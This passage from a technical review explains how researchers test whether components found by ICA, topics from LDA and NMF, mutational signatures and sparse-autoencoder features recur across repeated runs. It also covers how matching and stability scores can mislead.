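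Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on about two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of the brain. They reduced 122 channels to 20 dimensions and ran FastICA 15 times from random starting points. The two most reliable components were eye movements and the third was the heartbeat. A digital watch and muscle activity from biting were also among the top seven. The ranking was sensible because earlier work had identified all of these as real sources, though they are disturbances rather than brain activity. In repeated experiments, the same four components always ranked highest, while the biting components became less reliable, especially with a different measure of non-Gaussianity.

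The fourth component was just as repeatable, but nobody knew what it was, and Himberg and Hyvärinen considered it extremely interesting for that reason. With Esposito, they applied the method to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as well as MEG. *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization* (Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito, 2004) recommends investigating the physical or technical origin of reliable components that have no obvious interpretation.

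The 2003 paper gives no cutoff or automatic rule for loose clusters. It treats their estimates as unreliable and leaves the user to explore how they group together on a plot. In the MEG data, reducing the number of clusters from 20 to 13 left the 11 most reliable ones unchanged and merged the other nine into two. *Icasso algorithm*, the documentation for a later implementation called stabilized-ica, attributes unstable estimates to numerical problems, a model that does not suit the data, or a small sample. The index alone cannot distinguish these causes.

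Changing the algorithm helps to separate the first cause from the others. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* applied Icasso to four algorithms on the same fMRI data. If a component recurs in every run, its cluster should contain exactly one estimate from each, so the study counted the clusters whose size differed from the number of runs. On data from a sensory stimulation task, Infomax produced no such clusters across all the numbers of runs tested, while FastICA produced 21 and COMBI produced 48. Someone who used only COMBI might have blamed the data for disagreement that Infomax avoided. The count measures only consistency between runs, so Infomax's components could still be wrong.

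### RAICAR: one component from each run

An Icasso cluster may contain two components from one run and none from another. Yang, LaConte, Weng and Hu avoided this in 2008 with RAICAR, short for "ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility". As Pendse and colleagues describe it, the algorithm computes the absolute correlation between every pair of components from different runs and starts a group with the most similar pair. It then adds the component from each remaining run that best matches either member of the pair. It sets this group aside and repeats the search with the remaining components. With K runs of N components each, this gives N groups of K components, one from each run.

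A group's reproducibility is the average correlation over all pairs of runs:

$$R=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}|r_{ab}|$$

Pendse and colleagues use this version, whereas the original averaged only correlations above a threshold. RAICAR ranks the groups by R and averages the members of each reproducible group to get a final component. Two Gaussian directions at random angles in a plane would have an R of about 0.81, however many other components the mixture contained, because each run contains a match within 45°.

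Users of the original RAICAR chose a cutoff for R by eye or arbitrarily. Pendse and colleagues replaced this with a null distribution. They pooled the components of all runs, randomly assigned them to artificial runs, and repeated the matching many times. A component's p-value is the share of these shuffled scores at least as high as its own. The artificial runs keep the general appearance of the components, so their scores are harder to exceed than scores from random numbers would be.

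One study clustered the components of many ICA runs to look for networks of brain regions that are active together when people rest. With one run for each of 23 people, four previously published networks were reproducible at the 5% level and two more narrowly missed that threshold. With 50 randomly chosen groups of five people, eight published networks passed, along with six that the literature did not usually list. Two random groups of five out of 23 share about one person on average, so the second result partly reflects shared data.

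These comparisons vary the people, so they are much more demanding than restarts. The paper shows that R is far higher for repeated runs on one person than for runs on different people, so a cutoff suited to one comparison would be wrong for the other. A low p-value in a restart test would also show only that the runs agree more than shuffled components do, so Gaussian components would pass if every restart found them at the same chance peak.

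### Are reproducible components correct?

In *An algorithm for separation of mixed sparse and Gaussian sources*, Akkalkotkar and Brown (2017) tested this by mixing known sources. One source had heavier tails than a Gaussian, one had lighter tails, and three were Gaussian. They generated 500,000 samples, drew subsets of various sizes down to 5,000, and applied RAICAR to each subset. Runs on the same subset differed only in their starting point.

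The two non-Gaussian sources were almost perfectly reproducible at every sample size, and RAICAR recovered them perfectly from the full dataset. The Gaussian components' reproducibility scores were erratic and sometimes extremely high. High agreement between restarts therefore did not show that a component was a true source, a result we would expect from the calculation for two Gaussian sources.

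Their remedy, MIPReSt, runs RAICAR on the full data and again on many random halves, and records how much each component's reproducibility changes. In a second experiment, they mixed two non-Gaussian and three Gaussian sources into ten dimensions and extracted ten components, five more than there were sources. The non-Gaussian sources had high reproducibility scores that did not change. The Gaussian sources sometimes scored high, but their scores varied widely between halves. The five surplus components almost never recurred. Five speech recordings mixed with five Gaussian sources gave the same pattern. Restarts alone exposed the surplus components, but exposing the Gaussian sources required changing the sample.

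MIPReSt has its own weakness because it tracks changes in the score rather than changes in the components. All of these simulations contained at least three Gaussian sources. With exactly two and the fourth-power objective described earlier, restarts would agree perfectly within each half of the data, but the angle they agreed on would differ between halves. The score would never change, so noise would be classified as real sources. Comparing the components from different halves directly would avoid this.

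### Components that are stable only as a group

Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, compare the components themselves. Their method also shows which other components an unstable component gets mixed with.

They run ICA once and then bootstrap the separated components instead of the original measurements. Since the components are already separated, a second ICA run on a bootstrapped dataset should leave them almost unchanged. Any rotation that it does apply is a sign of instability. A rotation in many dimensions can be written in terms of one angle αᵢⱼ for each pair of components, which describes the turn in the plane that the pair spans. The method calculates the variance of each angle over all the bootstrapped datasets and defines the uncertainty of component i as its worst case:

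$$U_i=\max_j \mathrm{Var}(\alpha_{ij})$$

For a mixture of one Laplace source and two Gaussian sources, the angle between the Gaussian sources varies widely, while their angles to the Laplace source hardly vary. If the angle between the Gaussian sources were uniformly random between −45° and 45°, its variance would be about 0.21 squared radians. The two Gaussian components are therefore unreliable individually, but the plane they span is reliable because neither mixes with the Laplace source. A 2002 follow-up paper by Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues uses resampling to find such stable multidimensional components. Unstable SAE features can similarly share a stable subspace.

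Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller (2003), in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise*, found the same kind of group without bootstrapping. They replaced about 15% of each component's variance with Gaussian noise, randomly remixed the components, and reran ICA many times. They used a "grouping matrix" to record which original components repeatedly appeared together in the new ones. Their test mixture contained speech, music, a sine wave, a cosine wave, uniform noise and two channels of Gaussian noise.

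An algorithm that relies on non-Gaussianity produced five groups. Speech, music and uniform noise each formed their own group, the two Gaussian channels formed a pair, and the sine and cosine formed another. Neither wave in the second pair is Gaussian, but a sine and a cosine of the same frequency trace a circle when plotted against each other, and a circle looks the same after any rotation. They also violate ICA's assumption of independence, since knowing one wave's value leaves only two possible values for the other. An unstable pair can therefore come from Gaussian sources or from dependent ones, and the stability of the plane does not distinguish the two cases.

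The groups also depended on which property of the sources the algorithm used to separate them. A different algorithm, which uses correlations over time, put all three noise channels, uniform and Gaussian, in one group because none of them has any pattern over time.

Meinecke and colleagues used such differences to choose a method. They mixed two audio signals, one channel of uniform noise and two of Gaussian noise, and compared JADE, which relies on non-Gaussianity, with TDSEP, which relies on correlations over time. JADE gave low uncertainty for everything except the Gaussian channels, while TDSEP gave low uncertainty only for the audio. But TDSEP's estimates for the audio were more stable and far more accurate. Its directions were off by less than a hundredth of a degree, compared with about 8° for JADE. In other simulations, components with low uncertainty nearly always had small errors,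 while those with high uncertainty had errors of all sizes.

They then analysed MEG recordings of a person who heard alternating 30-second periods of music and silence. None of the 23 JADE components was stable. TDSEP found three stable ones: a slow drift that such recordings always contain, a measurement artefact, and a signal that followed the music, with a correlation of 0.7. The best JADE component had a correlation of only about 0.3. The recording did have recoverable components, and JADE's instability correctly indicated that its assumptions were poorly suited to finding them. Of the examples in this section, this one comes closest to using instability as a test of whether a method applies. It worked because the researchers could compare JADE with a second method and check the components against an external signal.

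### Choosing the number of components in gene expression

ICA can also describe the activity of thousands of genes across tumour samples as a sum of hidden factors, such as cell division or the presence of immune cells. Nobody knows in advance how many factors there are. *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (Kairov, Cantini and colleagues, 2017) used Icasso to choose the number in 37 cancer datasets with 13,027 samples in total.

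For each number of components M between 2 and 100, the researchers ran FastICA 100 times and ranked the resulting clusters by their quality index. The ten most stable components changed little as M grew, but the average stability fell because large values of M added many components with an index between 0.2 and 0.4. They plotted the ranked scores for every M on one graph and fitted two straight lines, one to the steep declines typical of small M and the other to the long tail of unstable components. They recommend the number of components at which the lines cross, which they call the "maximally stable transcriptome dimension". It was 29 for METABRIC, their largest breast cancer dataset, and generally between 15 and 30 for relatively large datasets.

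This rule is of little use unless stability between restarts is connected with biology. To test this, Kairov and colleagues decomposed six independent breast cancer datasets, collected with different technologies, and checked which components appeared in more than one. Components that ranked higher for stability were more likely to recur in other datasets, and stability predicted recurrence much better than kurtosis or the amount of variance explained. This is good evidence that restarts provide useful information here, since the other datasets came from different patients and could not share the chance features of the first sample.

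The recommended number did not sharply separate real components from spurious ones. In METABRIC, a known inflammation signal was reliably detectable only with more than 38 components, well above the recommended 29. A general immune component appeared with as few as four, and from 30 onwards it split into separate components for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells, which also made biological sense. A component for connective-tissue cells called myofibroblasts remained detectable at large M but became less stable above 45.

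Large values of M also produced many components that depended on one to three genes. Many of these were unstable between restarts, but some recurred in the other breast cancer datasets. The genes they depended on in METABRIC overlapped strongly with a set already known to be more active in tumours with oestrogen receptors. Discarding every component beyond the recommended number would have lost some real signals, particularly those carried by only a few genes.

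## Topic models and matrix factorization: matching topics between runs

Topic models have no uniqueness condition as easy to state as the theorem for ICA components. People also read topics as short lists of words, so a change in a few top words can change an analyst's account of what a collection is about.

Most research on restarts in this field concerns LDA and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). NMF takes a table A, with a row for each document and a column for each word, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

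$$A\approx WH,\qquad W\ge 0,\; H\ge 0$$

Each row of H is a topic, given as a weight for every word, and W holds the weight of each topic in each document. NMF usually starts with random values in W and H. Common LDA software assigns every word of every document to a random topic, then reassigns the words one at a time, drawing each new topic at random with probabilities that depend on the other assignments. A new seed for LDA therefore changes the later random draws as well as the starting point.

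### How topics appear and disappear

*How Many Topics?* (Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, 2014) gives an example using 9,551 *New York Times* articles from 1999, labeled with four categories. With four topics, NMF often, but not always, split sport into baseball and basketball. When a run split sport, two topics remained for the other three categories, so at least one category had no topic of its own. The bad local optima of k-means have the same structure, but here splitting sport may fit the words better than keeping it whole.

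NMF can also have different solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the first makes up between 30% and 70% of every document. Two topics of one word each can reproduce every document exactly, but so can two topics that mix the words 70–30 and 30–70, or 80–20 and 20–80. Only documents that were nearly pure examples of one topic would rule out the alternatives.

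### Comparing words, rankings and documents

The most detailed comparison uses each topic's full distribution over the vocabulary. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, use the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

$$\mathrm{JSS}(P,Q)=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\Vert M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\Vert M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms in base 2, the similarity is 1 for identical topics and 0 for topics with no words in common. Topics can also be compared by the cosine similarity of their word counts. Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, cite a study that matched topics only when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, the threshold also used in the two SAE studies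 described earlier.

Since analysts usually see only the top words, many studies compare those. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in both lists together. Greene and colleagues give this example:

- album, music, best, award, win
- sport, best, win, medal, award

The lists share three words out of seven, so their Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43. Yet one topic is plainly about music and the other about sport, and the shared words would suit any subject with prizes. Their remedy, the average Jaccard, computes the index for the top word alone, then for the top two, and so on, and averages the results:

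$$\frac{1}{5}\left(0+0+\frac15+\frac17+\frac37\right)\approx 0.15$$

The score falls because the lists differ at the top. Plain Jaccard values also look lower than the fraction of each list that is shared. Two ten-word lists with seven words in common share 0.7 of their words but score 7/13, or 0.54.

Analysts can also ignore the words and compare how two runs group the documents. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene assign each document to its heaviest topic and compute the normalized mutual information between the two groupings, which is 1 when they are identical. They call the average of this score over all pairs of runs "document stability". To measure "term stability", they match topics between runs with the Hungarian algorithm and average the Jaccard index of the matched topics' top ten words.

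Their other measure pools the top words of all topics in each run and counts the words that appear in only one of the two runs' pools. It cannot detect words that move from one topic to another. The printed formula gives 2 rather than the stated maximum of 1 for runs with no words in common, so its values are safer to use for comparing methods than as percentages.

LDA and NMF were each run 100 times, with seven topics, on 11,527 *New York Times* articles from 2003. Term stability was 0.53 for LDA and 0.76 for NMF, and document stability was 0.66 for LDA and 0.78 for NMF. None of the 4,950 pairs of LDA runs grouped the documents identically. One run's sport topic had "coach" and "players" among its top ten words, while another had "yankees", "mets" and "nets" instead.

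Different comparisons can give different answers. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) points out that two LDA runs can have different-looking topics and still arrange the documents in the same way. Someone who uses topics only to find similar documents may therefore need less agreement between word lists than someone who interprets each topic. In the paper's experiments, the arrangement changed most between seeds with 5 topics and least with 200, whereas disagreement between k-means runs tends to rise with the number of clusters.

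### Choosing the number of topics

Greene and colleagues proposed choosing the number of topics, k, by stability. For each k from 2 to 12, they fitted a reference model to all the documents from a non-random starting point. They then ran NMF 100 times, each from a random start on a random 80% of the documents, and averaged the runs' agreement with the reference model. This was a harder test than restarting alone because the data varied as well as the start.

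They tried it on eight collections with known categories. In six, stability peaked at the labelled number of categories, and usually at a smaller number too. For articles from *The Guardian*, stability peaked at the correct six topics and also at three, where books, fashion and music had merged into one topic on culture. For the 1999 *New York Times* articles, stability dipped at the labelled number because the sport topic sometimes split. Several collections also scored highly at k = 2, generally because every run found one small outlying topic and put everything else into the other.

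Greene and colleagues also ran the procedure on 500 randomly generated documents, which contained no topics, and saw no strong peak in stability. They treat a flat curve with low stability as a strong sign that a collection has no coherent topics. This is their closest result to a test of whether the method applies, but they tried it on only one artificial collection. The whole curve matters because stability can be low at a single k even when a collection has recognizable subjects, as in the *New York Times* example.

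A stability curve that stays high is also hard to use for choosing the number of topics. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) applied the method and found high stability even beyond 25 topics. The study used 20, which high stability alone would not single out.

### Removing the disagreement

Belford and colleagues tried to make the results repeatable by combining many runs. Their basic ensemble runs NMF 100 times from random starts, stacks the topics from all the runs into one table, and applies NMF to that table to extract a final set of topics. A second version, K-Fold, divides the documents into ten parts and fits ten models, each from a non-random start and with a different part left out. It repeats this with ten different divisions and combines the resulting 100 models.

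On ten labelled collections, the term stability of ordinary NMF ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, while K-Fold scored at least 0.93 on all ten. K-Fold also matched the human labels best, or tied for best, on five collections. Overall, the five methods differed significantly in stability but not in accuracy.

Results on the 1999 *New York Times* articles show how far stability and accuracy can diverge. Coherence here measures how strongly a topic's top words tend to occur together, and the last column gives the normalized mutual information with the human labels.

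| Method | Term stability | Document stability | Coherence | Match with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, random start | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| NMF, random start | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| NMF, non-random start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Basic ensemble | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| K-Fold ensemble | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

NMF with a non-random start was perfectly stable but matched the labels worst. Its coherence was as high as any other method's, so neither stability nor coherence would have revealed the poor match. The reason is probably that the non-random start always split sport into two topics, which random starts did only some of the time. Greene and colleagues' reference model for the same articles, also fitted from a non-random start, has the same split, with two topics on sport and two on finance.

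An algorithm that always starts from the same arbitrary numbers will return the same topics every time, even for randomly generated documents, so its stability carries no information about the data. Belford and colleagues call this "redundant stability". Anyone who wants to use disagreement between runs as a diagnostic has to measure it before adding a fixed start or an ensemble.

### Choosing one representative run

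Rieger and colleagues leave LDA unchanged and choose the run that most resembles the others. To measure resemblance, they pool the topics from R runs of K topics each and cluster them by the overlap of their most important words. Ideally, each cluster contains exactly one topic from every run. If cluster g holds t_r topics from run r, its departure from this ideal is

$$U(g)=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lvert t_r-1\rvert\cdot\sum_{r=1}^{R}t_r$$

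An algorithm cuts the tree of clusters wherever the cuts make the total departure smallest. The stability score, S-CLOP, is

$$\text{S-CLOP}=1-\frac{\sum_g U(g)}{K(R-1)}$$

The score equals 1 when every cluster is ideal and 0 when no topic has a match. With four runs, a topic with no match adds ¼ × 3 × 1 = 0.75 to the total.

They fitted 50 topics to 7,657 *USA Today* articles from June to November 2016. For four selected runs, the total departure was 25 out of a possible 150, so S-CLOP was 0.83. They then made 100 sets of 100 runs, and a run's average similarity to the others in its set ranged from 0.796 to 0.877. When they chose the most representative run from each of 100 groups of 50, the chosen runs' average similarity to one another was between 0.862 and 0.895. Even with groups of ten, it was between 0.842 and 0.880. They recommend at least 50 runs.

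Choosing a run from the middle of the distribution makes the published result easier to reproduce but does not make the topics more accurate. Such runs resemble each other more than runs drawn at random do, whatever the distribution contains.

Choosing a representative run also hides topics that only some runs find. The four runs above included two of the most representative and one of the least. That last run contained topics on video games, terrorism and a debate about gender that had no close counterpart in the other three. These are recognizable subjects for a newspaper in 2016, but a reader who saw only a representative run would not know that LDA had found them. The reader also would not know which topics in the representative run were unusual. Each of the three more typical runs, including the two most representative, had one topic with no match in any of the others.

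Reporting a recurrence rate for each topic would avoid both problems. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), which used a topic model to study what people mean by "openness", scored every topic against the topics from five other seeds. It allowed several topics to match the same one, so a topic that split or merged would not count as missing. This works for finding topics that disappear entirely, but it would count the split of sport into baseball and basketball as agreement.

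### Consensus matrices

A consensus matrix shows how much the runs disagree. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, developed it for gene-expression data, where tissue samples take the place of documents and genes the place of words. After each NMF run, they assigned every sample to its strongest component. Each entry in the matrix is the share of runs that assigned a given pair of samples to the same component, so if the runs agree, every entry is 0 or 1. Brunet and colleagues found 20 to 100 runs sufficient.

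Their 38 leukemia samples came from acute myeloid leukemia (AML) and from the B-cell and T-cell types of acute lymphoblastic leukemia. With two clusters, NMF always separated AML from the lymphoblastic samples. Another clustering method, the self-organizing map, found that division in about 70% of runs, but in the other 30% it grouped the T-cell samples with AML. A representative run would have shown only the more common division. In the consensus matrix, the entry for a T-cell sample and an AML sample is about 0.3, which shows both the alternative grouping and how often it occurs.

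To choose the number of components, Brunet and colleagues cluster the samples hierarchically using the consensus matrix, then calculate how well the distances in the resulting tree correlate with the distances in the matrix. This "cophenetic correlation" is 1 for perfect agreement, and they look for the point where it begins to fall as the number of components grows. *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* describes this as the most common criterion. For the leukemia data, the criterion supported two, three and four clusters. Three clusters largely matched the known types of leukemia. The fourth was equally repeatable, but its biological meaning was unclear.

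The criterion was less sensitive on text. Greene and colleagues found that it exceeded 0.8 on all eight of their collections and was often close to 1. It also missed the six sections of *The Guardian* that their own measure detected.

### A pipeline that rejects unstable solutions

Cancer researchers use NMF to work out what caused the mutations in tumours. Sunlight, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair each produce a characteristic mix of mutation types, called a mutational signature. In the standard analysis, tumours correspond to documents, 96 types of mutation to words, and signatures to topics.

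SigProfilerExtractor, which Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, introduced, builds a stability test into this analysis. By default, it works as follows:

1. For each number of signatures from 1 to 25, run NMF 100 times from random starts. Before each run, resample the mutation counts to imitate chance variation.
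2. Cluster the signatures so that each cluster contains one from every run, and report the average of each cluster as a consensus signature.
3. Score each cluster's stability by its silhouette, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance between its members and b is their average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1.
4. For whole genomes, reject the solution unless the average stability exceeds 0.80 and no signature scores below 0.20. For exomes, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, the recommended limits are 0.70 and 0.10.
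5. For whole genomes, choose the smallest remaining solution that reconstructs the data about as well as the largest one does.

The tool rejects whole solutions rather than individual signatures, so an unstable signature can pass if the others are stable enough. Nine signatures with a stability of 0.90 and one with 0.25 average about 0.84, which passes. The silhouette also depends on the distance to the nearest cluster. If a signature's copies lie 0.02 apart on average, it scores 0.8 when the nearest cluster is 0.1 away but only 0.2 when that cluster is 0.025 away. Two similar signatures can therefore score low even when both recur in every run. Rejected solutions remain in the output, where users can examine them.

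*FGFR4-associated APOBEC3 mutagenesis characterizes HER2-enriched subtype of human breast cancer*, for example, applied the rule with 500 runs for each number of signatures and the 0.80 threshold.

Islam and colleagues compared the tool with 13 others on simulated tumours with known signatures. In data with 5% noise, it found 20% to 50% more of the true signatures and produced a fifth as many false ones. It did almost as well when it selected the number of signatures itself as when given the correct number. That is good evidence for the selection procedure, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the stability limits from that of the reconstruction test.

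In *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis*, Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2023) found a case where the stability scores were misleading. They simulated tumours from 11 signatures that formed two groups of similar signatures, made ten datasets of each size, and ran the tool with 30 repetitions instead of 100.

| Tumours | Datasets with all signatures recovered | Average stability | Lowest stability of any signature |
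|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Stability was highest with few tumours, when the tool wrongly failed to separate the similar signatures, much as k-means with too few centers can merge the same groups every time. With more tumours, the tool began to separate them, and the individual signatures became harder to reproduce. Average stability then stayed just above 0.80, which suggests that the limit was restricting how many signatures the tool extracted. A stricter limit might have led it to reject the correct solution.

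### Are stable topics better topics?

Magsarjav and colleagues tested this on simulated text. They generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents from the same ten topics, fitted LDA 50 times to each, and compared the fits with one another and with the true topics. They repeated this for five types of topic. The fits generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics, and did so for all five types when compared on full word distributions. LDA therefore made much the same errors in every run. One possible cause is that the fits used the software's default settings, which may have biased them all in the same way.

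The exception was the top-word lists of topics that shared no vocabulary. For these topics, LDA's lists matched the true lists at least as well as they matched each other between runs. This result is hard to interpret because every word in such a topic was equally likely, so its true top ten was arbitrary.

Stability still gave some guidance on the number of topics. For most types of topic, disagreement had a dip or a bend near ten, the correct number. Coherence also indicated about ten when the topics were clearly separate, but generally indicated too few when they overlapped. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts in 20 labelled categories, the top words were most repeatable near 20 topics, while the full distributions were most repeatable at 13, the smallest number tried. Coherence kept rising beyond 20.

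A stable model can also contain a topic that means little to a reader. When Greene and colleagues fitted five topics to Wikipedia pages from ten categories, agreement was high, at 0.87. Four topics made sense, but the fifth had "opera", "stakes", "car", "engine" and "horse" among its top words. The pages that did not fit the other four topics had ended up in the fifth, and the high agreement suggests this happened regularly.

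Comparisons between methods give more support to stability as a sign of quality. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, found that neural topic models were both less stable than an established classical method and less closely aligned with human-chosen categories. Combining several runs reliably gave better results than the individual runs. These results do not show that the more stable topics within one model are the better ones.

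Newer methods still disagree between runs. Many of them convert each document into a vector with a language model and then cluster the vectors. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that standard versions often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index compares two groupings of the same documents, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0.72 is far above chance, but it means that many documents are grouped differently when the seed changes.

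Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, build topics from SAE features instead of words. They count how often each feature is strongly active in a document and fit a topic model to the counts. On eight datasets, their topics matched or exceeded those of other models on coherence, and a language model judge consistently preferred them. Restarting such a topic model tests only the last stage, because the SAE stays fixed. An SAE trained from another seed might supply different features, which could change the topics even if the topic model gave the same result on every restart.

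## Sparse autoencoders: deciding whether two runs found the same feature

Whether a second SAE has learned different features depends on what counts as the same feature. Each SAE feature has an encoder row, which determines when the feature is active and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Removing the feature also has a particular effect on the network's output. Two features can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another, so researchers have to choose which to compare as well as how to match features between runs.

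### Matching by direction

Most studies compare decoder directions. The cosine similarity of two directions d and d′ is

$$\cos(d,d')=\frac{\langle d,d'\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert}$$

where ⟨d, d′⟩ again sums the products of matching entries. Suppose two runs have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
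| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B. With three features in each run, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 is paired with B3. All three cosine similarities exceed the usual cut-off of 0.7, and their average is 0.90. Matching from run B to run A gives a different result. The feature most similar to B2 is A1, but their similarity is 0.60, which is below the cut-off, so only two of run B's three features have a match.

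One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total. Here that assignment is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with an average of 0.78. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2 or B3 and lower the total. A1 therefore falls below the cut-off even though run B contains a direction almost identical to it.

Nearest-neighbour matching is better for checking whether a direction exists anywhere in the other dictionary, while one-to-one matching is better for checking whether two dictionaries have the same contents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nearest neighbours. It labels features stable if they have a match in all the other runs and unstable if they have a match in none, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

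In practice the two rules rarely disagree. The exceptions Paulo and Belrose found were features like A1, whose nearest neighbour was already paired with another feature.

Duplicate features can inflate the score under either rule. If both runs contain ten copies of one direction, even one-to-one matching pairs all ten. Choi and colleagues trained a stripped-down version of their method on a vision model and got an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between seeds, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were duplicates. With a penalty on similar features that are active together, only one duplicate remained and the average fell to 0.78. Agreement scores are therefore easier to interpret alongside a count of duplicates.

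### Requiring the encoder to agree

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7. The average cosine was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the others.

Agreement on a partner is a much weaker condition than a high cosine, because the best available partner may still be a poor one. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, the fragments into which a language model divides text. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also had both cosines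 above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. One pair with middling cosines matched a feature for medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

The frequent agreement on partners may be partly due to the runs starting from the same initial weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, that would be very unlikely if the initial weights were different.

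*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average nearest-neighbour cosine, the share of features whose nearest-neighbour cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass the stricter rule. Readers can therefore see how much of the agreement depends on the choice of rule.

### One score for two dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose summarizing the comparison with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of m features,

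$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac1m\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle a_i,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the maximum over all one-to-one matchings π. For the example above, PW-MCC is 0.78. The score ignores the lengths of the directions. It also ignores their signs because it uses the absolute value, so it counts two features in a standard SAE that point in opposite directions as a perfect match.

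PW-MCC takes its name from ICA, but it averages cosines between directions rather than correlations. Choi and colleagues use "MCC" for the correlation between two features' coefficients across inputs, so MCC scores from different papers may not be comparable. An average also hides how agreement varies between features. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that most pairs are nearly identical and the rest are almost unrelated.

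Song and colleagues checked whether features with similar directions also have similar meanings. They generated an explanation for each feature in the matched pairs and asked a language model to rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Similarity in direction is clearly related to similarity in meaning, but each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group is too wide to show whether a cosine of 0.7 is enough to call two features the same.

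### Why direction is not enough

A decoder direction determines what a feature adds but not when the feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare activations with a separate score:

$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

Here h(x) is a feature's coefficient on input x, and the sums run over all inputs. The score is 0 if the two features are never active together and 1 if their coefficients are always proportional.

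Decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when the reconstruction is perfect, as two examples show. First, suppose all the data lie along a single direction and differ only in strength. One feature reconstructs the weak inputs and another reconstructs the strong ones, both using that direction. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Second, suppose every input contains two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, and a separate feature reconstructs each direction. The two features always have the same coefficient, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

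If two runs both contained the weak-input and strong-input features, decoder matching could pair the weak-input feature in one run with the strong-input feature in the other and still give a perfect score. However, the proof allows any encoder, while a plain SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero, so it could not switch a feature off just because the feature's direction had become stronger.

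Choi and colleagues found a smaller gap in trained SAEs. MP-SAE, a variant that selects features one at a time, nearly matched their own method's agreement on directions but had much lower agreement on coefficients. Plain and TopK SAEs did better than other existing variants on coefficients but worse on directions. Matching features by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave the same ranking of methods.

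Similar directions can also have different effects on the network's output. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse the simple case in which the later layers act as a fixed matrix J. The similarity of two features' effects is then

$$s_{jk}=\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

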